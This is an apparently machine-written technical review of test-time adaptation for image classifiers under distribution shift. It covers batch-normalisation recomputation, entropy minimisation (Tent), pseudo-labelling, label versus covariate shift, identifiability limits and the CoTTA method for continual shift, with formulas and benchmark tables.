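# Test-time adaptation under continual shift, gradual change, label shift and outliers

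## How a trained classifier adapts to unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that let a trained model adjust itself, or its outputs, during deployment, using only the unlabelled data it receives. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. These classifiers do well on pictures that resemble their training set and much worse on pictures taken in fog, through a dirty lens or with another hospital's scanner. Correct labels for the new pictures would allow ordinary retraining, but labelling takes people time, and labels mostly arrive late or not at all. The unlabelled pictures keep arriving, however, and contain evidence of how conditions have changed.

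The *source model* is the trained model before any adaptation, and the *source data* is the data it was trained on. A *domain* is one set of conditions for collecting data, such as night-time or a particular scanner. The *stream* is the test data in order of arrival, usually in small batches. Every method has to do better than leaving the source model frozen, which takes no extra compute.

### Neighbouring problems

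Two older fields, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, address the same mismatch before deployment. Domain adaptation trains on labelled source data together with unlabelled data from the target domain, so its users must know the target domain in advance and hold both datasets at once. Privacy rules or the size of the data often prevent that. Domain generalisation trains on source data alone, often from several domains, in the hope that patterns common to them will also hold in new ones. Both produce a frozen model, as Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. A frozen model cannot recover if conditions change in ways the training data didn't cover.

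Researchers disagree about what "test-time adaptation" covers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) uses the term for any adaptation of a trained model to unlabelled test data. This includes making many passes over a complete test set before predicting anything, adapting to a single batch and then resetting to the source model, and the online case, in which the model sees each batch once and carries what it has learned into the next. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines the term more narrowly. It requires adaptation to happen along with prediction, and treats work on a complete test set as a separate problem, source-free domain adaptation. The online case is the one that matters for streams that change.

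In supervised continual learning, as in test-time adaptation, a model works through a sequence of tasks. But a continual learner gets labels, may go over each task several times, may keep old examples to rehearse, and often knows when one task ends and another begins. An adapting model normally has none of these advantages. When a continual learner forgets, it loses its ability on earlier tasks, whereas an adapting model, according to Maharana and colleagues, loses the general competence its makers checked before deploying it.

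### The online protocol

At step $t$ a batch of images $x_t$ arrives. The model, with its current parameters $\theta_t$, predicts a class for each image, and those predictions count towards its score. It then computes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number to be made smaller, from the batch and its own outputs, and takes one gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t;\theta_t)$$

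Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The batch is then discarded. The model never gets feedback on whether its predictions were right. The final score is the average over the whole stream, including early batches processed before the model had adapted much.

Methods vary in the order of these steps. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the earliest, which updates the network before predicting. The network has a side task that needs no human labels, which is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the online version, the network takes one gradient step on this task for each incoming image, which changes layers that the side task shares with the classification task. The network must have learned the side task during training,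 so anyone with an ordinary trained classifier has to retrain it. Most later methods try to avoid this.

### The corruption benchmarks

Nearly all the early evidence comes from three benchmarks, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by algorithmically corrupting the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They used 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather-like effects (snow, frost, fog, changed brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two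 collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions don't change which object an image shows, so the original labels still apply.

Papers often report results on ImageNet-C as *mean corruption error* (mCE). For each corruption, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network used as a baseline. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions. It is easy to confuse with the plain error rate, but ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7% without adaptation and misclassifies 60.8% of the images.

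Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark for fixed networks and discouraged training on the corruptions. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued that testing only fixed networks underrates what many deployed systems could do. A car driving through a hailstorm, for example, records hail in frame after frame, and its classifier can use those unlabelled frames to adapt. They proposed reporting scores both with and without adaptation.

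### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest mechanism involves no learning at all. Batch normalisation is a network layer that puts every feature on a standard scale. For each channel $c$, meaning one feature measured at every position in the image, it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma_c\,\hat{x} + \beta_c$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch. Afterwards the network normally stores averages from training and uses those for good.

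If fog weakens every edge in an image, a channel that responds to edges produces smaller values. The stored mean and variance no longer fit those values, so the next layer receives inputs outside the range it was trained on. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recorded these internal values in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* and found this displacement. They replace the stored statistics with $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ computed from each test batch, averaging over all its images and positions, which requires changing one line of code.

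A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so Schneider and colleagues blend old and new:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{s} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{t}$$

and likewise for the variance. The subscript $s$ marks the stored source value, $t$ the test value, $n$ is the number of test images, and $N$ says how many images' worth of trust the stored value deserves. With $N=16$, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17 and a batch of 16 gets one half. Even one image helped, bringing ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 71.4% mCE. Eight images gave 65.0%, and the full set 62.2%. With no blending at all ($N=0$) it took about eight images just to match the frozen model, and the gains levelled off at around 32.

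To test where the benefit comes from, Nado and colleagues also computed statistics on the first batch of each corruption, froze them, and reused them for all later batches. Performance barely dropped, so the useful information is about the corruption, and any representative batch provides it.

Recomputing the statistics has clear limits. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities together, it barely changed the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues still saw a benefit with up to 19 corruptions mixed together, though their main measure there was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on batches of 500. Recomputing can do harm when there is no systematic shift to correct. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set much like the original, it lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. Networks trained on very large datasets also gain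 little. One trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images got slightly worse, with mean corruption error (mCE) rising from 45.7% to 47.3%, perhaps because its stored statistics already reflected many poor-quality photographs.

### Entropy minimisation

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added learning to this recipe. Their method, also called Tent (for "test entropy"), keeps the recomputed statistics and then trains the model to be more confident. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction:

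$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share.

When a two-class model gives the first class a probability of 0.7, the entropy of its prediction is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the entropy, which is Tent's loss, to 0.33 nats whether or not the first class is correct. The ordinary supervised loss, minus the log of the probability given to the true class, does depend on which class is correct. The same change improves that loss from 0.36 to 0.11 if the first class is correct, and worsens it from 1.20 to 2.30 if the second is.

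Making predictions more confident should help because, on corrupted images, confident predictions are right more often than hesitant ones, and heavier corruption raises both entropy and error. An update that sharpens the predictions for a whole batch therefore tends to follow those that were mostly right. Tent updates only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters. Every image in the batch shares them, so the model cannot simply push each prediction to certainty independently. When Wang and colleagues updated all parameters, the model never improved on the frozen source model. The link between confidence and correctness is loose, with a rank correlation of 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in true loss across the 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-100.

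By default, Tent predicts on each batch before it updates, so an update benefits only the next batch. The table gives the errors that Wang and colleagues reported at the highest severity. For this comparison, they adapted the model on the test set before predicting, to put it on equal terms with methods that cannot run online.

| Method | Data used to adapt | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
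|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | none | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | source and test | 18.3 | 38.9 |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | source and test | 16.7 | 47.0 |
| Test-Time Training | test, after special training | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Recomputed statistics only | test | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | test | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | test | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Tent has the lowest error in both columns without using the source data, but recomputed statistics alone account for more than four fifths of its gain over the frozen model. On ImageNet-C, where Tent ran online, entropy minimisation contributed more, reducing error from 49.9% with recomputed statistics alone to 44.0%.

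Tent did not always help. When a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) was tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, because it made the model more confident in predictions that were mostly wrong. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent cut error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. The model picks its most probable class $i$ for an image and trains on the usual supervised loss, $-\log p_i$. In the general version, a "teacher" copy of the network issues the labels, a "student" copy learns from them, and the teacher is updated at intervals to match the student. Soft pseudo-labels keep all of the teacher's class probabilities instead of only the most probable class. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution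 shifts, use self-learning*, observe that entropy minimisation is nearly the same as pseudo-labelling, because the loss for soft pseudo-labels becomes the entropy if the teacher is updated instantly.

Hard pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation give different weight to uncertain predictions. In the two-class case, let $z$ be the model's raw score in favour of the leading class, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both losses push $z$ upward, with a gradient of magnitude $1-p$ for the pseudo-label loss and $z\,p(1-p)$ for the entropy loss. For an image at $p=0.51$, these are 0.49 and about 0.01. The pseudo-label loss therefore pushes hardest on predictions near $p=0.5$, which are the most likely to be wrong. The common fix is to discard images below a confidence threshold, which leaves the model less to learn from.

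Rusak and colleagues instead changed the loss to $(1-p_i^{\,q})/q$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_i^{\,q}$, so uncertain labels count for less and no image has to be discarded. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it reached 50.5% mCE, against 53.5% for Tent as published and 51.6% for entropy minimisation that they had tuned themselves. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C, entropy minimisation did better. The choice between the two seems to matter less than careful tuning. Both also worked on a network pretrained on the 3.5 billion Instagram images, where recomputing the statistics had failed, and the new loss cut that network's mCE from 51.7% to 40.9%. However, these experiments allowed a few passes over the test data, which the strict online protocol does not.

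### What the first methods took for granted

The early experiments shared a set of favourable conditions, some of them explicit and some built into the test beds.

Early studies of test-time adaptation mostly assumed one fixed test domain. Rusak and colleagues state that they study a fixed shift, not a gradual one, and Wang and colleagues treated each combination of corruption and severity as a separate target. Forgetting hardly matters in that setting. Sun and colleagues, who also tested gradually increasing noise, argued that a model has already classified the earlier images and may even benefit from forgetting the training distribution. This argument weakens when conditions keep changing over a long period, because the model then trains on its early mistakes, which leads to later mistakes.

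These methods assumed that test batches would be well mixed and balanced across classes. In their formal set-up, Nado and colleagues draw test images independently from a single distribution. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues shuffled their test data, and the benchmarks contain equal numbers of images per class. Video frames from a moving car are neither shuffled nor balanced. A batch of 64 consecutive frames may show little except other cars, so its channel means reflect the cars as much as the weather.

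Maharana and colleagues report that most work on continually changing streams still assumes that every image belongs to a known class, which they call the closed-set assumption. The classifier's probabilities must add up to one over a fixed list of classes, so a classifier of cats and dogs will label a plastic bag as one or the other, and entropy minimisation will increase the probability it assigns to that label.

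Finally, the researchers assumed in their experiments that nobody picks inputs to mislead the model, although such attacks were already known. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguished average performance under common corruptions from worst-case performance under an adversary, and chose to measure the average. Wang and colleagues described adversarial inputs as a threat to real-world use and suggested that test-time adaptation might help counter them.

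## The kinds of change in a stream and what unlabelled data can reveal

The corruption benchmarks contain one kind of change: the pictures get worse, while the objects in them and the proportions of the classes stay the same. A deployed classifier meets other kinds too, and an update that helps with one can do harm under another. Most of them differ in which part of the data's probability distribution changes. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $p(x,y)$ for the frequency of each pair in a domain. There are two ways to factor it:

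$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

$p(x)$ is how often each input occurs, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the input, $p(y)$ is the class proportions, and $p(x\mid y)$ is what the inputs of each class look like. The first four definitions and examples below come from Maharana and colleagues. They treat unknown classes separately because the other shifts are all defined for a fixed list of labels.

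| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A model trained on clear-weather driving meets fog |
| Concept | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Road-surface features that meant "safe" on a dry road mean "unsafe" on a wet one |
| Conditional | $p(x\mid y)$ | $p(y)$ | The class "car" was mostly saloons in training and is now mostly trucks |
| Label | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | A model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients screens a region where the disease is common |
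| Unknown classes | the list of classes | nothing in particular | A delivery robot crosses the road, and the model has no class for it |

The categories overlap. A car looks different in fog than in sunshine, so fog changes $p(x\mid y)$ as well as $p(x)$, and it also counts as conditional shift if the traffic stays the same. The wet road is a case of concept shift only if the model's features don't capture wetness. If the camera picks up the sheen on the asphalt, the inputs are different, so $p(x)$ has changed.

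Liang and colleagues add that covariate shift is the natural assumption when inputs cause labels, and label shift when labels cause inputs. For example, a disease causes the shadow on an X-ray. If an epidemic doubles the number of patients, diseased lungs should still look much the same, so this is label shift.

### What changes and how it changes

These definitions don't specify how a shift unfolds over time. Fog can thicken over an hour, appear suddenly at the end of a tunnel, or return every morning. The same covariate shift can therefore be gradual, abrupt or recurring, and a method that works on one pattern may fail on another.

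Correlation between neighbouring samples is a separate matter again. A car parked opposite a school at four o'clock sees almost nothing but children, although the proportions over the whole day haven't changed. Over a short window, this is hard to tell from label shift. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, model the two properties separately. For change in the distribution they add up the distances between successive distributions, where distance means how far, on average, one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the next. For correlation they use a number $\varrho$ between 0 and 1, which limits how much the past can alter the probability of events $i$ steps later to at most $\varrho^i$. In their bound, a correlated batch of size $B$ gives an update as steady as an independent batch of size

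$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + 4\sqrt{\varrho}/(1-\sqrt{\varrho})}$$

With $\varrho = 0.25$ the denominator is 5, so 64 frames are worth about 13 independent ones.

### Label shift changes the right answer for the same picture

Bayes' rule connects the two factorisations: $p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)/p(x)$. Take a picture that is equally typical of classes A and B, so that $p(x\mid A) = p(x\mid B)$. If the classes are equally common, the probability of A is 50%. If the proportions become 90/10, it is

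$$p(A\mid x) = \frac{0.9\,p(x\mid A)}{0.9\,p(x\mid A) + 0.1\,p(x\mid B)} = 0.9$$

The picture is the same and so is the appearance of each class, but most pictures of this ambiguous sort now come from A. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, give the general form, with $s$ for source and $t$ for the current stream:

$$p_t(y\mid x) \propto \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,p_s(y\mid x)$$

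The correction can reverse a fairly confident decision. If the source model correctly gives a picture an 80% probability of being B when the two classes are equally common, that probability falls to 31% when only 10% of pictures are B.

Label shift normally breaks the condition that defines covariate shift, an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$, but the literature is not consistent about this. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) present LAME, which corrects a frozen model's outputs. They assume covariate shift and derive two types of change under it, "prior shift" in $p(y)$ and "likelihood shift" in $p(x\mid y)$. Maharana and colleagues treat label shift as a separate case with its own condition.

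With overlapping classes, the LAME version holds only if the ambiguous picture above stays at 50% when the proportions move to 90/10. The picture would have to become nine times as typical of B as of A, so the appearance of the classes would have to change by exactly enough to cancel the new proportions, and there is no reason to expect that. The LAME version can also hold if every picture belongs to one class with certainty, because $p(y\mid x)$ is then always 0 or 1 and a change in proportions does not affect it.

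That is a fair description of most photographs of everyday objects, but not of the classifier, which may be unable to tell a blurred cat from a blurred dog when a person could. The class proportions matter again when the only evidence is what the network has retained of the picture. So the conflict is partly about whether $p(y\mid x)$ refers to the whole picture or to the network's features. The separate treatment is more useful for correcting an uncertain model.

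### A street where 90% of objects are pedestrians

Suppose a driving model usually labels about 10% of the objects it detects as pedestrians, and within a minute the share rises to 90%.

A model may start predicting "pedestrian" more often for several reasons. A football match may have just ended, in which case the model is right and should stay as it is or favour "pedestrian" more when a shape is unclear. Fog may instead have turned signposts, bins and parked motorcycles into upright grey smears. The model should then recompute its normalisation statistics and rely less on its recent labels, because favouring "pedestrian" would make matters worse. A fleet of delivery robots may also have arrived, with "pedestrian" the nearest class available. The model should flag those inputs and exclude them from any update.

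The last possibility is that the street is ordinary and the model has broken down because earlier updates pushed it towards giving the same answer to everything. The remedy is to undo the updates, but if the crowd were real, this would discard adaptation that was working. Reset rules, which restore the source model when the adapted model's outputs look degenerate, are subject to the same ambiguity.

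The model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimisation at three learning rates on a stream sorted by class. Entropy fell over time, as intended, and the entropy curves gave no practical way to tell the runs apart, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three rates. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on the same blurred ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed. Final entropy ranged from 0.241 to 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy.

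Besides the predictions, a designer can check the images themselves, since fog, for example, lowers contrast across the whole frame. Running a frozen copy of the source model on the same frames also shows whether the updates have changed the predictions. But disagreement between the frozen and adapted models could mean that adaptation has either ruined the model or repaired it.

### Why more unlabelled data does not settle the matter

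The difficulty has a general form, which rests on four premises:

1. An adapting system's behaviour depends only on its source knowledge, the unlabelled inputs and perhaps chance.
2. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs fixes only $p(x)$ and the order of arrival. It doesn't fix $p(y\mid x)$.
3. At least two ways of assigning labels fit the same source knowledge and the same inputs.
4. The best response under one assignment is a bad response under the other.

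The system then behaves identically in both cases, so it behaves badly in at least one.

*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a model is accurate on the target. In its example, every source label is 0 and the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the unlabelled data would be the same. A model that always answers 0 would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without further assumptions, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be identified only if the available knowledge determines $p_t(y\mid x)$ uniquely. Estimating a model's accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the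 best model.

Total label reversal is an extreme case, but Garg and colleagues also give an example in which label shift and covariate shift are both ordinary possibilities. Inputs are single numbers from two bell curves, class A on the left and class B on the right. Suppose the curves have unit width and centres two units apart, and the source data come equally from both. In the target, 90% of inputs come from the left-hand curve. The unlabelled data are identical under either kind of shift. Under label shift, A now makes up 90% of the data, and an input halfway between the centres is A with 90% probability. Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, so the same input is still equally likely to be A or B.

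A classifier that keeps its threshold at the halfway mark has an error rate of about 16% under both label shift and covariate shift. Moving the threshold to suit 90/10 proportions cuts the error to 7% under label shift but raises it to 22% under covariate shift. The designer cannot tell from the inputs alone which of these will happen.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, use this to derive a lower bound on the error rate of any rule for choosing between adaptation methods. If two equally likely situations yield the same evidence but have different best actions, the rule chooses wrongly at least half the time. If the evidence differs, the error rate is at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical evidence and 1 for evidence that never coincides. At TV = 0.2, for example, the rule is wrong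 at least 40% of the time.

Jhawar and Wang also consider two classes centred at $-\mu$ and $+\mu$ whose overall mean moves to the right. With $\mu=1$, the mean becomes 0.8 if everything moves 0.8 to the right, but also if nothing moves and the right-hand class grows to 90% of the data. The threshold should move to the new mean in the first case, but to the left in the second, because right-hand examples have become more common. A histogram could separate the two cases because their full distributions differ, but the mean cannot, and recomputed batch-normalisation statistics are similarly coarse evidence.

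The strict argument applies only when the inputs are identical. A crowd and a fog bank produce different pixels, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that can tell them apart. But telling them apart requires knowledge of what fog and crowds look like, which has to come from outside the unlabelled stream.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

The best-known results concern domain adaptation, where the learner still has the labelled source data, unlike a test-time method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examine three common assumptions used to justify domain adaptation: covariate shift, similar input distributions in the source and target (judged by the regions where the available classifiers can disagree), and the existence of a single available classifier that does well on both domains. They prove that covariate shift together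 with either of the other assumptions is not enough. Similar inputs and a good joint classifier are enough together, with or without covariate shift.

In their simplest example, the source inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny distance and all have label 0, while the target inputs lie at the even multiples between them and all have label 1. The two sets of inputs have almost indistinguishable distributions. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains and so none changes its label. Yet a classifier that learns the source perfectly is wrong nearly everywhere on the target. The proof extends this to every learner by considering two cases, one where the even points are all labelled 1 and one where they are all labelled 0. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to one. So for every learner, at least one of the labellings leads to an error rate of at least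 one half, with probability at least one half.

Another pair of tasks has the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target inputs, but opposite target labels. In the first task, reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, brings the error towards zero, while ordinary training is always wrong. In the second, the results are swapped. Making the two domains look alike inside the network can also fail. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but adaptation fails because the appearance of the classes has shifted.

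These worst-case theorems show that a bad task exists for every learner, but not how often such tasks occur. Labels that alternate between neighbouring points, for example, are uncommon in photographs. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over the tasks a learner might face, weighted by their probability. The best learner then gives each input its most probable label, given the data and this prior knowledge. The best achievable error is 50% if both labellings of the even points are equally likely, and 5% if experience makes one of them 95% likely.

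Dong and colleagues show that even the average error has a lower bound, set by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after the learner has seen all its data. With ten classes and two bits of uncertainty, for example, no learner can expect an error below about 32%. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of samples required can grow without limit even under strong assumptions, but they also describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably reduce the number of labels a learner needs.

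### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

Each useful assumption rules out some of the rival explanations in advance. Under pure covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ is already known for target inputs within the range of the source data. Under pure label shift, only the new class proportions are unknown, and one can estimate them from the model's predictions if its confusion matrix, the table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class, is invertible. Baby and colleagues note that the matrix is invertible when the source model is reasonably accurate and every class occurs in the source data. On the pedestrian street, someone who assumed that only proportions could change would conclude that the crowd was real, and would be wrong if the cause were fog.

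Knowing that a stream changes in small steps is not enough to infer its labels from unlabelled data. Suppose the inputs never change, but each day another 1% of them switch from label 0 to label 1. After a hundred days every label has flipped, although the unlabelled stream has looked constant throughout. Small steps help when the classes also form clusters separated by gaps and each cluster keeps its label. A cluster that moves by less than the gap can then be recognised as the same cluster, and its members can be given its label. If clusters could make larger jumps, two of them could swap places between batches.

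Zhou and colleagues make a more abstract assumption in their proof that adaptation can recover after a shift. Besides bounded steps, they require the label-free loss $\psi$ (entropy, say) to point in roughly the same direction as the true loss $\ell$:

$$\langle \nabla\psi_t, \nabla\ell_t\rangle \ge \alpha\,\|\nabla\ell_t\|^2 - \zeta$$

Here $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta$ is an allowance for mismatch. The condition requires that steps which reduce entropy mostly reduce error too. This plausibly explains why Tent works when it does. But the true loss depends on labels, so nobody can check the condition from the unlabelled stream. Even when the condition holds, adaptation recovers only the best model that the label-free loss can find near the source parameters, and that model may not be very accurate.

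Ariq and colleagues derive a rule that adapts a model only when it can guarantee an improvement. The rule requires either an assumed limit on how far $p(y\mid x)$ has changed or an audit using a few labels.

### Acting without knowing the cause

One might reply that a method needs to identify only the right action, not what has happened. The corruption experiments support this, since recomputing normalisation statistics helps with noise, blur and fog without distinguishing between them. In Jhawar and Wang's precise version of the reply, the best action is identifiable if at least one action is best in every situation compatible with the evidence, even when those situations differ in everything else. If the driving system can slow down, doing so is such an action under all four explanations of the 90%.

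Sometimes the size of a shift alone determines whether adapting helps. Jhawar and Wang consider two balanced classes, with centres at $\pm\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, that can only move sideways together. Moving the threshold to the mean of a batch of $n$ samples works better than leaving it alone once the classes have moved by more than roughly $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}/\sqrt{n}$. For $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the break-even point is about 0.45 with 25 samples and 0.22 with 100. Below that point, noise in the estimated mean causes more error than the shift does.

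The reply fails when the explanations that remain possible require different updates, and this happens with real methods on standard benchmarks. Jhawar and Wang gave five options (the frozen model, recomputed statistics, Tent and two later methods) the same CIFAR-100-C images in two orders, one shuffled and one in which neighbouring images tended to share a class. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, drawings and paintings, it differed in 33 of 36. No selection rule that ignores order can respond to this difference.

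On DomainNet-126, a rule that used 11 numbers describing how the source model's outputs drift along the stream picked the best option 93% of the time, compared with 46% for a rule whose evidence ignored the order. These rules had learned from other deployments with known labels, so they too relied on outside knowledge. When Jhawar and Wang randomised the CIFAR deployments, using the order no longer helped. The order-aware rule lost 0.34 percentage points of accuracy relative to the best choice, and an order-blind one lost 0.21.

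## Continual shift: adapting through a sequence of conditions

Early researchers usually reset the model to its source weights before adapting it to a new corruption. A deployed system can't rely on such resets, because nothing signals when conditions change, for example from fog to rain. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) removed the resets. In its setting, domains follow one another without announced boundaries, and every update carries over to later domains. Researchers now call this setting continual test-time adaptation. The paper also introduced a method for it, CoTTA.

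### Error accumulation and forgetting

Error accumulation begins with a wrong prediction. Suppose a model mistakes a van in fog for a bus. An update that minimizes entropy makes the model more confident in "bus", so it is more likely to mislabel the next van and be updated in the same direction again. Errors can accumulate this way even if the fog never changes.

A model can forget even if it makes no wrong predictions while adapting. For example, a model may adapt perfectly to night driving by moving its normalisation parameters to values that suit dark images. Those values no longer fit at sunrise, so the model does worse in daylight than it did before the night.

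Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured forgetting by adapting a ResNet-50 to one ImageNet-C corruption with Tent, the entropy method, and then testing it on ordinary ImageNet images. Tent raised accuracy on the corrupted images but lowered it on the clean ones, even though the model was still adapting during the clean test. They restored the source model before each new corruption, so the drop in clean accuracy did not depend on a long sequence of corruptions.

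Wang, Fink and colleagues gave the clearest picture of accumulating errors when they ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without a reset. Its error was 37.2% on the first corruption, 58.4% on the eighth and 90.4% on the last, compared with 41.2% for the frozen source model on that last corruption. They attribute the rise to both accumulating errors and forgetting. The error curve doesn't show how much each contributed, because a model that has forgotten more also makes more mistakes, which it then learns from.

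### How CoTTA works

CoTTA keeps three versions of the network: a student, a teacher that supplies both the pseudo-labels and the final predictions, and the frozen source model. The student and teacher both start as copies of the source model. Each batch goes through four steps.

1. The teacher produces a soft pseudo-label $y'$ for each image. If the source model's confidence in the image is below a threshold, the teacher instead predicts on 32 randomly altered versions of it, with changed colours, positions, blur or noise, and averages the results. Low confidence serves as a sign that the image is far from the training conditions. The threshold is there because averaging sometimes hurt accuracy on images close to those conditions.
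2. The student takes a gradient step on the consistency loss, $-\sum_c y'_c \log \hat y_c$, where $\hat y_c$ is its own probability for class $c$. The loss pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with probability $p = 0.01$.

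The averaging and the slow teacher are meant to make pseudo-labels more accurate, and the random restoration is meant to limit forgetting. $\alpha$ is usually 0.999, and the usual CIFAR stream has 50 batches of 200 images per corruption, or 750 batches in all. Since $0.999^{750} \approx 0.47$, the source weights still make up nearly half of the teacher at the end of the sequence. In the student, a given weight returns to its source value once every 100 batches on average, or once every two corruptions. This caution probably explains why CoTTA can train every weight in the network, when doing so had made Tent worse than no adaptation.

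### What CoTTA gained

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested CoTTA on corruption sequences at the highest severity and on Cityscapes-to-ACDC, a driving task in which a model assigns a class to every pixel (semantic segmentation). They took a network trained on clear-weather street scenes (Cityscapes) and ran it on 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow (ACDC), repeating the cycle ten times. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and averaged over classes.

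| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ACDC mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 | 52.0 |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 58.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error drops to 18.6% if it is reset at the start of each domain, which requires knowing where the domains begin. CoTTA achieves a lower error without that information. Its slow teacher alone brought the error to 18.3%, adding averaging over altered images brought it to 17.4%, and adding restoration brought it to 16.2%. Restoration made almost no difference on the first corruption (24.5% to 24.3%) and more on the last (18.7% to 17.3%), as one would expect if it reduces forgetting.

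CoTTA adapts conservatively, so it starts behind Tent on CIFAR-100-C, with 40.1% error on the first corruption against Tent's 37.2%. But its advantage over recomputed statistics grows from 2.0 points on the first corruption to 7.7 on the last.

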